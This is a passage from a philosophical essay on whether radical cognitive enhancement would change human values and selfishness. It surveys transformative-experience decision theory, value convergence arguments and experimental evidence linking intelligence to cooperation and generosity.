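Suppose someone sets Agar's conclusion aside and just tries to work out whether enhancement would be good for her. The standard method is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

expected value = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method fails for some of life's most important decisions. Her example in *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), is a one-time offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they love it. They drink only the blood of farm animals. They say that life has a meaning it never had before, but that they can't explain it to a mere human.

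The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways in which becoming a vampire is transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you what it is like and you could not have learned that without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes central features of who you are, such as your core preferences and life goals. Each kind of transformation causes a different problem for the formula.

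Paul illustrates the first with breakfast in Thailand. You can order pineapple, which you like, or durian, a fruit you have never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. Say pineapple is worth 6 to you. If you order durian, you are certain to taste it, so you know the probability but not *u*, the value of the taste to you, which Paul says is in a sense "not defined".

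A natural reply is that you can estimate the value of an experience you haven't had. If half of first-time tasters love durian (10) and half hate it (0), the expected value is 5, so you should order the pineapple if you rate it above 5. Paul accepts that people can decide this way, but finds it unsatisfying for a decision like having a first child, where you care what your own life will be like, not how people in general react. This objection seems too pessimistic, since an uncertain estimate is still better than none. But the estimate depends on reports from people who have had the experience, and nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement.

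Personal transformation makes it hard to choose even when you have good information. Suppose you knew that you would rate life as a vampire at 9 once you were one, but you rate it at 2 by your present values. The formula takes only one number. You can't rely on your friends' enthusiasm to decide which to use, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you would become, instead of asking which life would be better.

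### Giving each self a vote

Richard Pettigrew faced a decision of this kind when he was thinking about adopting a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Under the rule he defends in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, probabilities come from the present self alone, and the value of each outcome is a weighted average of the values that the different selves give it.

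A hypothetical woman is considering a radical enhancement of her intelligence. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she would stay close to her family afterwards and a 40% chance that they would drift apart. She gives her past self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.5 and her later self 0.3. The ratings, out of 10, are invented.

| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Later self | Weighted average |
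|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Enhancement, family stays close | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Enhancement, family drifts apart | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3.9 |

Enhancement has an expected value of 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.4 × 3.9 = 6.48, less than the 7.2 for staying as she is, so she should decline. But if she changes the weights to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, enhancement scores 7.84 and staying as she is scores 7.1. The result changes because of the weight given to her later self, while the facts and everybody's values stay the same.

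The rule usefully makes the disagreement precise, but it still has the problem of the body snatchers. The later self gives 9 to losing touch with her family because the enhancement has stopped her minding. A treatment that left people delighted with everything would score very well if the rule gave later selves enough weight. The ratings also have to be on a common scale, and it's hard to know whether a posthuman's 9 means the same as a human's.

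### Choosing by present values

Blackford's simpler answer is that people can only choose by the values they have now. He finds in Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* the rival idea that humanity must serve some cosmic purpose, and asks why anyone should adopt such a goal if it serves nothing they already care about. He agrees with Agar about who should judge but reaches a different verdict, because present values already allow for some change and few people place much value on their values staying exactly as they are.

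Blackford thinks radical enhancement differs from ordinary transformative choices. The medical students in his example can at least watch doctors at work. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, calling the students' choice aspiration and radical enhancement something closer to an open-ended adventure. He describes such enhancement as "doubly unknown" because it would transform people, and in a way nobody has observed. He therefore wants society to proceed through moderate enhancements, pausing along the way to assess the effects.

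Enhancing people in steps is sensible when the effects are unknown, because others can observe the results of each step. It offers less protection against gradual drift in values. Suppose the person from the earlier example, who gives other people's gains a weight of 0.25, has ten enhancements that each lower that weight by 0.02. She would end at 0.05, yet she might approve of every step, because each time she would judge the change while caring slightly less about others than she did before. Comparing each result with a record of her original values would reveal the drift, though it would also flag changes she had good reason to welcome.

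### The motives of the people doing the enhancing

Some critics think the harm begins before anyone becomes posthuman. The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to enhancement because it expresses a "drive to mastery" that makes people forget how much of what they have is a gift. Hauskeller (2011) defends Sandel in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*. He criticizes Bostrom's picture of a 170-year-old posthuman who enjoys music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. He thinks looking at the world this way turns everything good into something merely worse than what might come next. Enhancement wouldn't change this, because a posthuman could always imagine something better.

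Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replies that people who became posthuman might exchange one set of intrinsic goods for another. He concedes that this may miss Hauskeller's point, which is about the attitude of people who want enhancement, not the condition of those who have it. Still, the attitude doesn't seem inevitable, since someone can love a village football match while knowing that professionals play better.

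In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Eventually, he warns, some generation would use eugenics and psychology to choose its descendants' motives. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed bound them too, but the people making these choices, whom Lewis calls "Conditioners", would regard moral feelings as products they manufacture. They therefore could not appeal to those feelings to decide which ones to make. Once they had explained away all judgments about what is good, they would have only their own desires to guide them. They would follow whichever impulse happened to be strongest, and impulses come from heredity, digestion and even the weather. Lewis concludes that natural impulses would control humanity just when it seemed to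 have conquered nature.

Lewis concludes too quickly that explaining a value means losing it. A father who learns that evolution explains his love for his daughter doesn't usually stop loving her. Blackford denies that any values have objective authority, yet he still has plenty of values to guide him. Lewis's argument is stronger against planners who could rewrite their own motives as well as other people's, particularly if values become as easy to alter as Roger Dearnaley, a writer on AI alignment, expects.

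### What would happen to self-interest

Most of this concerns what people want, not how selfish they are. A woman who tires of Austen and takes up an art form no human can follow may be just as generous as before. Paul's vampires, for example, have acquired a craving for blood, but they satisfy it with cows and chickens because they still don't want to kill people.

Losing relationships is different because much of people's concern for others is for particular people. If new friends replaced old ones, an enhanced person might care about others as much as before overall, but less about the people she left behind. Blackford worries that humans and posthumans might not feel the spontaneous empathy for each other that people now feel within their own species, and that cooperation could break down as a result. Agar fears that beings with far greater moral capacities would count as having a higher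 moral status, and might treat ordinary people as people now treat laboratory animals. The Notre Dame review answers that such beings might instead agree with the philosopher Peter Singer about animals and treat those below them better than humans do, though both this prediction and Agar's are guesses.

When these writers make predictions about self-interest, they mostly expect it to increase. Hauskeller argues that many people give blood or money to strangers out of gratitude for undeserved good fortune, so people who saw their talents as their own work would have no reason to help. They would still have some reason to help, since people also act out of sympathy, but losing one motive for generosity could well make them less generous. Agar predicts that people who had stopped ageing would become extremely afraid of death because they would have so many more years to lose. The Notre Dame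 review doubts this, noting that young people already take risks even though most of their lives are ahead of them.

The best case for expecting less selfishness is that enhanced people might need less. Someone who is never ill and can easily earn a living has fewer occasions to put herself first. But this changes her options without changing how much weight she gives to other people's welfare, so she might be just as selfish the next time something was scarce. Showing that self-interest itself would weaken requires explaining why greater ability would make other people's welfare matter more to her. The most likely explanation is that clearer thinking would lead her to care about it.

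## The view that enhancement brings people closer to their considered values

Some changes in what people care about look like corrections. A man who hasn't spoken to his brother for twenty years learns that someone else spread the story he blamed his brother for, and he stops hoping that his brother's business will fail. A woman who finds babies dull looks after her niece for a month and comes to love her. Both would say that they had been missing something, not that their values had been tampered with. The hopeful view is that enhancement would mostly cause changes like these, because cleverer people would see more clearly what they already have reason to want.

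This view also distinguishes growth from value drift. A change in values counts as growth if the earlier person would have wanted it with better information and clearer thinking, even if they didn't want it at the time. The converts in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* approve of their new values only because the aliens gave them those values. By contrast, the aunt's change is growth if, back when babies bored her, she would have wanted to love her niece had she known what it was like.

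Bostrom points out that people already try to reduce hatred and contempt they recognise as prejudiced, and to respond more sensitively to others. They often fail. If an enhancement helped a contemptuous person become as patient as she had always wished to be, it would be odd to object that the enhancement had changed her values.

### Values people cannot yet appreciate

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, makes the idea more precise with the philosopher David Lewis's dispositional theory of value. On this theory, your values are the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and had thought about them as clearly as you could. Wanting something is therefore not enough to make it a value. A smoker wants cigarettes, but if she would rather be free of the craving even when fully informed and clear-headed, cigarettes are not among her values.

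The theory is dispositional because it concerns how a person would respond, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. So a person can have a value without knowing it. Bostrom suggests that some things posthumans would care about may already be values for people today, even though they lack the senses or brainpower to appreciate them. If so, exploring posthuman life doesn't require anyone to give up their current values. In his later paper, he compares people today to children, who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love.

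The comparison is good, but it also shows a difficulty. Teenagers come to value romance partly because puberty changes what they respond to, not just because they learn more about it. If becoming "perfectly acquainted" with something can include changing a person's brain until she responds to it, almost anything could turn out to have been her value all along.

In his case for becoming posthuman, Bostrom also argues that people with a high level of some ability are generally the best judges of whether more of it is worth having. His impression is that they are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments but no prospect of money or fame, and guesses that the most musical would still work hardest at their music. If every gain within the human range is worth having, it would be strange for gains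 just beyond that range to be worthless.

He also gives a reason not to trust people's first answers about what they want. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they wanted to live to 100 or older. But when later asked to imagine reaching that age by exercising, watching their diet and avoiding alcohol and stress, 64% said it would be worth it. It makes little sense for a long life to become more attractive when it requires giving up alcohol, so at least some of these answers can't have been well considered.

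Bostrom admits that the argument from good judges has a weakness. The best musicians may be the people who loved music most to begin with, in which case their eagerness would reflect their original taste and not superior knowledge. His evidence is also mostly about abilities and long life, and a violinist's wish to play better doesn't show whether she is generous or self-absorbed.

### Whether an unknown value can be a reason

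Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), objects that values nobody understands can't give anybody a reason to act, because "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He agrees that a person can sensibly try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, since she can reason that it is safe and that she enjoys flying. But she has no such reasons for adopting posthuman values if they are as far beyond her as Bostrom suggests. Vaccari adds that posthumanity would result from countless people's separate choices, made for different purposes, so anyone who agreed to it would not know what they were agreeing to.

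Vaccari's objection is too strong as it stands. A six-year-old has a reason to learn to read even though she can't yet appreciate novels, because adults who were once in her position can vouch for them. There are no posthumans yet to vouch for posthuman goods, but people could still have a reason to take a small step and see what happens, and Bostrom himself recommends careful, incremental exploration. The objection works much better against accepting a known loss, such as growing apart from one's family, in exchange for goods that nobody can describe. Vaccari is also right that telling parents to explore hidden realms of value won't help them decide on any particular enhancement for their child.

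Vaccari also reports Agar's complaint that Lewis's theory can take values away as well as add them. A music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor may already have it among his values, if he would enjoy it once he knew it. But posthumans with a much keener sense of smell might treasure the scent of dog excrement, and Agar sees no reason to count that as a value for people now. A more worrying case is a mother who would want to be less attached to her children if she were perfectly informed and clear-headed. Lewis's theory then implies that her attachment, at its current strength, is not one of her values. Most mothers would probably conclude that something had gone wrong with the theory or with the better-informed self.

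### Extrapolating what everyone would want

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was looking for a goal to give a very powerful AI, and worried that people's stated wishes would be a poor one. A wiki entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong explains why with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A. You know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew what you know.

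Yudkowsky's proposal extends this to everyone and corrects for much more than missing facts. The AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and, according to LessWrong, pick out the desires that converge.

The AI would only predict what wiser people would want, whereas enhancement would make some people wiser. Cognitive enhancement would help people know more and think faster, but that is only part of what Yudkowsky asks for. He also asks for becoming more the person you wished you were, which is largely a matter of motives, and growing up together, which takes other people. A brilliant recluse who never overcame his spite would meet the first two conditions but not the others, so he would be a poor guide even to his own volition.

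Fred's case is also easy because his final value, getting the diamond, never changes. It is much less clear how to help him if, after a thousand years of thought, he would stop caring about diamonds and want something he now finds repulsive.

### Whether reasoning widens concern

None of this implies that people's considered values are less selfish than their present ones. The best-known argument that they are less selfish comes from Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer thinks that evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours. But people who live in groups also have to justify what they do, and "because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, so they have to give reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. Once people reason like this, it is hard to stop at the edge of the group. If my pain isn't more important just because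 it is mine, the same is true of my tribe's pain. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they intended to go.

If Singer is right, people who reason better should be more impartial. His argument assumes that people who see that their interests are not special will care less about them, which is doubtful. A tennis player may accept that her opponent's wish to win is as important as her own and still try to win. Similarly, an egoist can agree, without contradicting himself, that everyone else has as much reason to look after themselves as he does, so cognitive enhancement wouldn't reveal a mistake in his reasoning.

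Singer's argument works better for the many people who want to be able to defend their conduct to others. That desire might weaken in someone so powerful that he never had to justify himself. Experiments are needed to find out whether cleverer people are more generous.

### The abolition of slavery

History seems to support Singer's view. Slavery was legal in most of the world three centuries ago, and today no government defends it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, concludes that such changes are only weak evidence that people are converging on the right values. One reason is that people get most of their values from the society around them, so modern people can be expected to think history has moved in the right direction. People in a world where the slave traders had won might have thought the same about their own history.

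Values can also spread for reasons that have little to do with argument. Many countries abolished the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because they help industrial economies grow, and that advantage could disappear if human labour lost its economic value.

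Foreign pressure can't fully explain abolition, because it doesn't explain why Britain turned against the slave trade after profiting from it. Judging a change by the standards of people who lived before it partly avoids the problem of biased judges. Thomas Jefferson owned slaves while calling slavery a moral depravity, so abolition was a correction by his own stated principles. But Jefferson was also one of the cleverest men of his time, and he owned slaves until he died. He already knew what was wrong with slavery, so it is hard to see what a higher IQ would have added.

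Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that much moral progress happened because oppressed people argued, went on strike and organised. Farmed animals can't do any of these things. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. On Singer's account, reasoning should next extend moral concern to animals, yet people treated animals worse over that period even as they became far better educated. This suggests that reasoning does most good when the victims can join in the argument.

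### Whether reflective people would agree

The future might still be different, since enhanced people could reflect far more than anyone has so far. Forethought asks whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. A person may want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, or she may want particular things, such as helping the poor, and believe that they are best. If she learned that she was wrong, she would change course only in the first case. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people simply want more of the things they like, including their own power.

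They take little comfort from existing agreement about values. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing diseases. With enough technology, the first might aim for endless, uniform bliss, and the second for lives full of ambitions that people go on to fulfil.

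Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go. But if their directions differ by only five degrees, they will be almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Radical enhancement would make the process of reflection much longer, and might give people different kinds of minds along the way.

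If there are objective moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as very strange. People might learn it and feel no urge to act on it. Or, if believing something is right always motivates a person, they might avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If there are no objective moral truths, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

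Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence among humans alone is less likely than either general convergence or almost none. They think human nature is too vague to settle such precise questions, so anything that did settle them would probably be a feature of the world that could also persuade aliens and AIs.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would end up with the same values, but the hopeful view of enhancement doesn't require that. A woman who moves from a weight of 0.25 on other people's gains to the 0.5 she wanted has succeeded, whatever her neighbours do. If one of those neighbours would on reflection prefer a weight of 0.1, enhancement could bring both of them closer to their considered values while moving them further apart. Both would have succeeded by their own standards, but the result could be worse for everyone else.

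### Generosity without agreement

People might become more generous as they became richer, even if their values stayed the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the benefits of spending on yourself usually shrink faster than the benefits of helping others. Suppose a woman gets ln *c* units of satisfaction from spending *c* on herself, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of her spending adds the same amount. Each unit of money she gives away adds 0.01 to her satisfaction, because she cares slightly about other people.

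One more unit spent on herself adds about 1/*c*. This is more than 0.01 until she is spending 100 units, and after that she does better by her own standards if she gives the rest away. With 50 units she gives nothing, with 1,000 she gives 90%, and with a million she gives 99.99%. She cares about others exactly as much as she did before, even though her giving makes her seem far more altruistic.

The result depends on her running out of things to want for herself. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than a rival. If her satisfaction rose in proportion to her spending, she could keep everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. So great wealth has not had this effect so far, and new technology may provide many more ways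 for people to spend it on themselves.

### Different ways of reflecting

The hopeful view also assumes that each person has one set of considered values to move toward, which isn't obvious. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several choices someone has to make about how to reflect, including how much to trust her intuitions when they conflict with a simple principle, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far from her starting point she is willing to go.

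The order of experiences could also matter. A man might spend the ten years after his enhancement working in a hospice and the next ten trading shares, or do the two in the opposite order. He would end up with the same information either way, but the first decade would affect which arguments impress him in the second. He might finish with a weight of 0.6 on other people's gains in one case and 0.1 in the other, without making a factual mistake in either.

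Asking the final selves which route was better doesn't help, because each will probably favour the one that produced him. The man could decide in advance how he wants to reflect, but few people have clear views about that, and those who do may be wrong. He could reflect on how to reflect, but he would need a method for that too.

People also might not follow the values they would reach through ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill, citing an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, suspect that many people would see their ideally reflective self as an alien they don't want to become. They imagine someone buying his partner a birthday present. He suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection, he could no longer justify giving his partner's interests special importance. He would probably buy the present anyway, and it's hard to say that he would be making a mistake.

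Some changes of values are still better than others. The man who forgave his brother would probably have done so after any sensible kind of reflection, once he knew who had spread the story. When many different ways of reflecting lead to the same change, a person has good reason to welcome it. The hopeful view is most plausible for changes like that, and least plausible for the exotic posthuman values that Bostrom finds most exciting.

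### Trusting other people's reflection

Someone could trust where reflection would lead her own values and still worry about where it would lead other people's. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's warning that an extremely powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create an almost worthless future, and he asks why the same wouldn't be true of other humans. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases and still disagree completely about which possible world is best, so a being powerful enough to create its favourite world might create one that people who agreed with it about ordinary cases find worthless.

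Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Any of the lines will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another goes the opposite way to Warm Springs. Similarly, classical utilitarians have a lot in common today with negative utilitarians, who care mainly about preventing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Selfishness is an even simpler case, because if Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, both could think more clearly and still want different things.

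Carlsmith calls the hope that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". But taken to its limit, the opposite assumption leads to the absurd conclusion that a person must distrust everyone else, and even her future self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips.

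He thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that one being will control everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from ruling the rest. This seems right, and it means the danger from an enhanced person depends on how much power she has over others as well as on what she wants. Carlsmith adds that people who care about good things also need enough power to protect those things, so preventing a dictatorship isn't enough.

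### If people do not converge

Forethought is more optimistic about compromise than about agreement, because people who want different things can trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

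Trade works less well between people who want the same resources for slightly different purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. Either could strike a better bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with the other. So enhanced people whose values differed only in detail might gain little from trading with each other.

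Threats are a more serious problem. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. The second person is vulnerable to this extortion because she is less selfish. If enhancement made some people more compassionate and left others as they were, the compassionate ones could end up with less influence over the future. Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% before he considered the arguments about convergence and trade.

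There is a similar disagreement about posthumans. *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human in its values with others, such as Faggella, who think a great future must be radically different. The thread raises the possibility that the two groups could trade. Perhaps those who wanted to stay human could keep the Earth while the others settled elsewhere. But the people who stayed human would probably be much weaker, so they could rely on such a deal only if the posthumans could not break it or had their own reasons to keep it.

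## Whether people who think better are less selfish

If Singer is right that reasoning widens people's concern, then people who reason better should on average care more about strangers. Economists and psychologists have tested this with games, tax records, surveys and DNA samples, and cleverer people usually look a little more generous. It is harder to tell whether they care more about other people or are better at getting what they want from others. The largest difference in behaviour comes from experiments where the cleverer players showed no sign of being less selfish.

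### Cooperation in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 48 units if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator 12. Defecting therefore pays more in any single round, whatever the other player does.

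Across all versions of the experiment, the players were 792 students at the University of Warwick. They took an intelligence test on one day and came back on another to play. In the main version, high scorers and low scorers played in separate sessions, and hardly any guessed how the experimenters had sorted them. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, and when a game ended everyone got a new partner. The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, while the low scorers stayed at around 40%.

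A player who cares only about money can have a good reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Suppose some players always defect, while others cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The table shows the average total each kind of player would earn.

| Player and partner | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with another | 192 | 96 |
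| Conditional cooperator with a defector | 87 | 37 |
| Defector with a conditional cooperator | 125 | 75 |
| Defector with another | 100 | 50 |

In the longer games, a purely selfish player does better as a conditional cooperator if at least 16% of partners are conditional cooperators. In the shorter games, the threshold is 38%. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, both high and low scorers cooperated little, apart from one unusual session of high scorers. If the high scorers had cooperated out of concern for their partners, they should have cooperated more than the low scorers in the short games as well.

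Other details suggest that the difference was one of skill. The two groups made similar choices in their first round. Afterwards they were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. In a different game, where nobody could gain by abandoning a successful agreement, both groups cooperated well. But the low scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which earned them 2 extra units but lost them their partner's trust. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. The high scorers were no more forgiving, and if anything they punished defection more reliably.

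When high and low scorers played together, cooperation rose in both groups and their earnings converged, so the cleverer students don't seem to have exploited the others. This is encouraging for anyone who has to live with enhanced people. According to *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at American colleges found 5 to 8% more cooperation for every 100 points on a college's average SAT score, though colleges with higher scores differ in many other ways.

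But the Warwick students in the mixed sessions didn't know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence and found that cooperation fell, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. This study may be a better guide to a society in which only some people are enhanced, because people with a visible implant or a well-known genetic history might find it hard to hide their advantage.

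### Giving with nothing to gain

Playing the prisoner's dilemma only once removes the chance of future rewards, but a player's choice still depends on what they expect their partner to do. With the Warwick payoffs, someone who gives other people's gains a weight of 0.25 should cooperate only if they think there is at least a 49% chance that their partner will. Two people who care equally about others could therefore make opposite choices because one is a better judge of strangers.

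The dictator game avoids this problem. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept the division. If intelligence made people less selfish, cleverer players should give more, but the evidence is mixed. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) reviews laboratory work on giving, including dictator games and games with a common fund. It cites four studies in which more intelligent people gave less, three in which they gave more and two that found no association. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes work by Yamagishi and colleagues in which players who consistently maximised their own earnings had higher IQs. These players may behave selfishly only when they expect no future consequences, since they are also good at judging when generosity will benefit them.

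Laboratory games involve small sums and few people. The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from Elinder and Erixson's own study of 1.2 million Swedish men. Nearly all had taken an intelligence test at 18 or 19 as part of compulsory military enlistment. Decades later, tax records showed whether each man had given at least 200 kronor, about $20, to a major charity in a single gift between 2012 and 2015. Other records showed whether he had voted in the 2009 European election and whether his household owned a car that ran on a cleaner fuel.

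A man who scored one standard deviation higher, or 15 IQ points, was 41% more likely to give, 30% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives nearly the same figures for the published version. Clever men may also have had generous parents or grown up in places where people vote, so Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins. A twin who scored one standard deviation higher than his brother was 26% more likely to give, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to have such a car. Adjusting for income, education and family situation made little further difference.

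The twin comparison rules out many other explanations, including the parents' values and the neighbourhood. But the records did not distinguish identical twins from fraternal ones, who have different genes, and some of those genes might affect generosity separately from intelligence. It's also unclear how much these behaviours reveal about motives. Voting is partly a habit, and someone may buy a car that runs on ethanol because they like new technology.

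Charity is the best measure of the three, but beliefs could still explain some of the gap. Someone who has read more about what charities achieve may expect a gift to do more good, and so donate without caring more about strangers than someone who doesn't. Elinder and Erixson also list theories in which clever people give more out of self-interest, either because they can earn the money back more easily or because they better understand how a reputation for generosity will help them.

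Asking people directly gives a smaller difference. Elinder and Erixson matched test scores to a survey in which 581 of the men rated their own altruism. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic, enough to move an average man from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The Global Preference Survey, in which Falk and colleagues (2018) questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries, also shows a positive link, which Elinder and Erixson put at 0.04. But the people in that survey rated their own mathematical ability, which is a poor substitute for tested intelligence, and those who overrate their mathematical ability may also overrate their altruism.

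### Whether thinking it over makes people selfish

Some researchers suspected that thinking has the opposite effect. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) put people in groups of four, gave each of them 40 cents and let them contribute to a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally. Each cent contributed therefore cost the giver half a cent and brought the other three a cent and a half in total, so contributing was worthwhile for anyone who valued other people's money at more than a third of their own. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier.

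If people contribute more when they have less time to think, an enhancement that made them more reflective could also make them more selfish. An earlier experiment found this pattern, but the finding did not hold up well. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories, which had agreed on the method in advance. Across everyone assigned to the two conditions, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, whereas in the original data they contributed 8.6 points more.

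The replication also revealed a likely reason for the original result. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure failed to answer in time. When the laboratories left out everyone who had broken the time limits, as Rand and colleagues had done, a gap of about 10 points reappeared. But people who can read the rules and decide in ten seconds may differ from slower people in how cooperative they are. Leaving out the slow ones means the two conditions no longer contain similar people, so the gap could exist even if time pressure changed nobody's choice.

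*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 experiments with 17,647 participants in total. The experiments encouraged intuition by rushing people, distracting them, tiring them out or telling them to trust their feelings. This increased cooperation by about 17%, but only in games where cooperating could never benefit the player. Rand argues that people learn from everyday life that cooperation usually pays, and apply the habit in the laboratory until they stop to think and notice that this case is an exception. On this account, people were already selfish, and reflection corrects their mistaken belief about the rewards rather than making them care less about others.

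A larger meta-analysis casts doubt on whether the effect exists. Kvarven, Strømland and Myrseth (2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a weaker effect of intuition, which disappeared without the six experiments that explicitly told people to rely on emotion. Those instructions may do more than change how people think, because they also hint fairly strongly at what the experimenter expects. Experiments on plain giving don't settle whether intuition favours altruism either.

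So a little extra thought seems to leave people about as generous as before. This is somewhat reassuring, but it has limited relevance to enhancement, because rushing people reduces how long they think without changing their ability. A lasting increase in ability would change what people notice, learn and talk about over many years.

### Early education

Researchers can't assign people to be more intelligent, but they have assigned some children to better schooling. In *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020) studied children who had been randomly assigned at age three or four to a full-time preschool, a programme for their parents or a control group. When the children were six to eight, they chose how to divide real rewards. Preschool made them favour equal shares more. The parenting programme made them care more about the total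 amount and less about how equally it was divided.

Because children were assigned at random, the programmes must have caused these differences. But the differences are in what children think is fair, and a child can come to favour equal shares between other people more strongly without becoming more willing to give up her own. Preschool also involves much more than training in thinking. Children spend all day sharing toys with a teacher who tells them to take turns, and that could easily explain a preference for equal shares.

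The Abecedarian Project, one of the oldest experiments of its kind, gave some children intensive early education. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* describes how they behaved as adults. In a repeated ultimatum game, they often refused unequal divisions, including ones that favoured them, even when refusing cost them a lot. In a separate trust game, they also planned further ahead.

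Turning down an offer that favours you leaves both players with nothing, so anyone who cared only about the two players' gains, and gave each any positive weight, would accept it. These adults were probably enforcing a fairness norm, perhaps to get fairer offers later. If so, early education taught them the norm and the patience to profit from it, which are valuable but different from caring more about the other player.

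### Siblings and genetic scores

Genes provide another kind of natural experiment. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait, such as performance on intelligence tests. Chance determines which variants a child inherits from each parent, so score differences between siblings are rather like the results of a lottery. They are also the differences that matter for genetic selection, because parents choosing among embryos are choosing among possible siblings.

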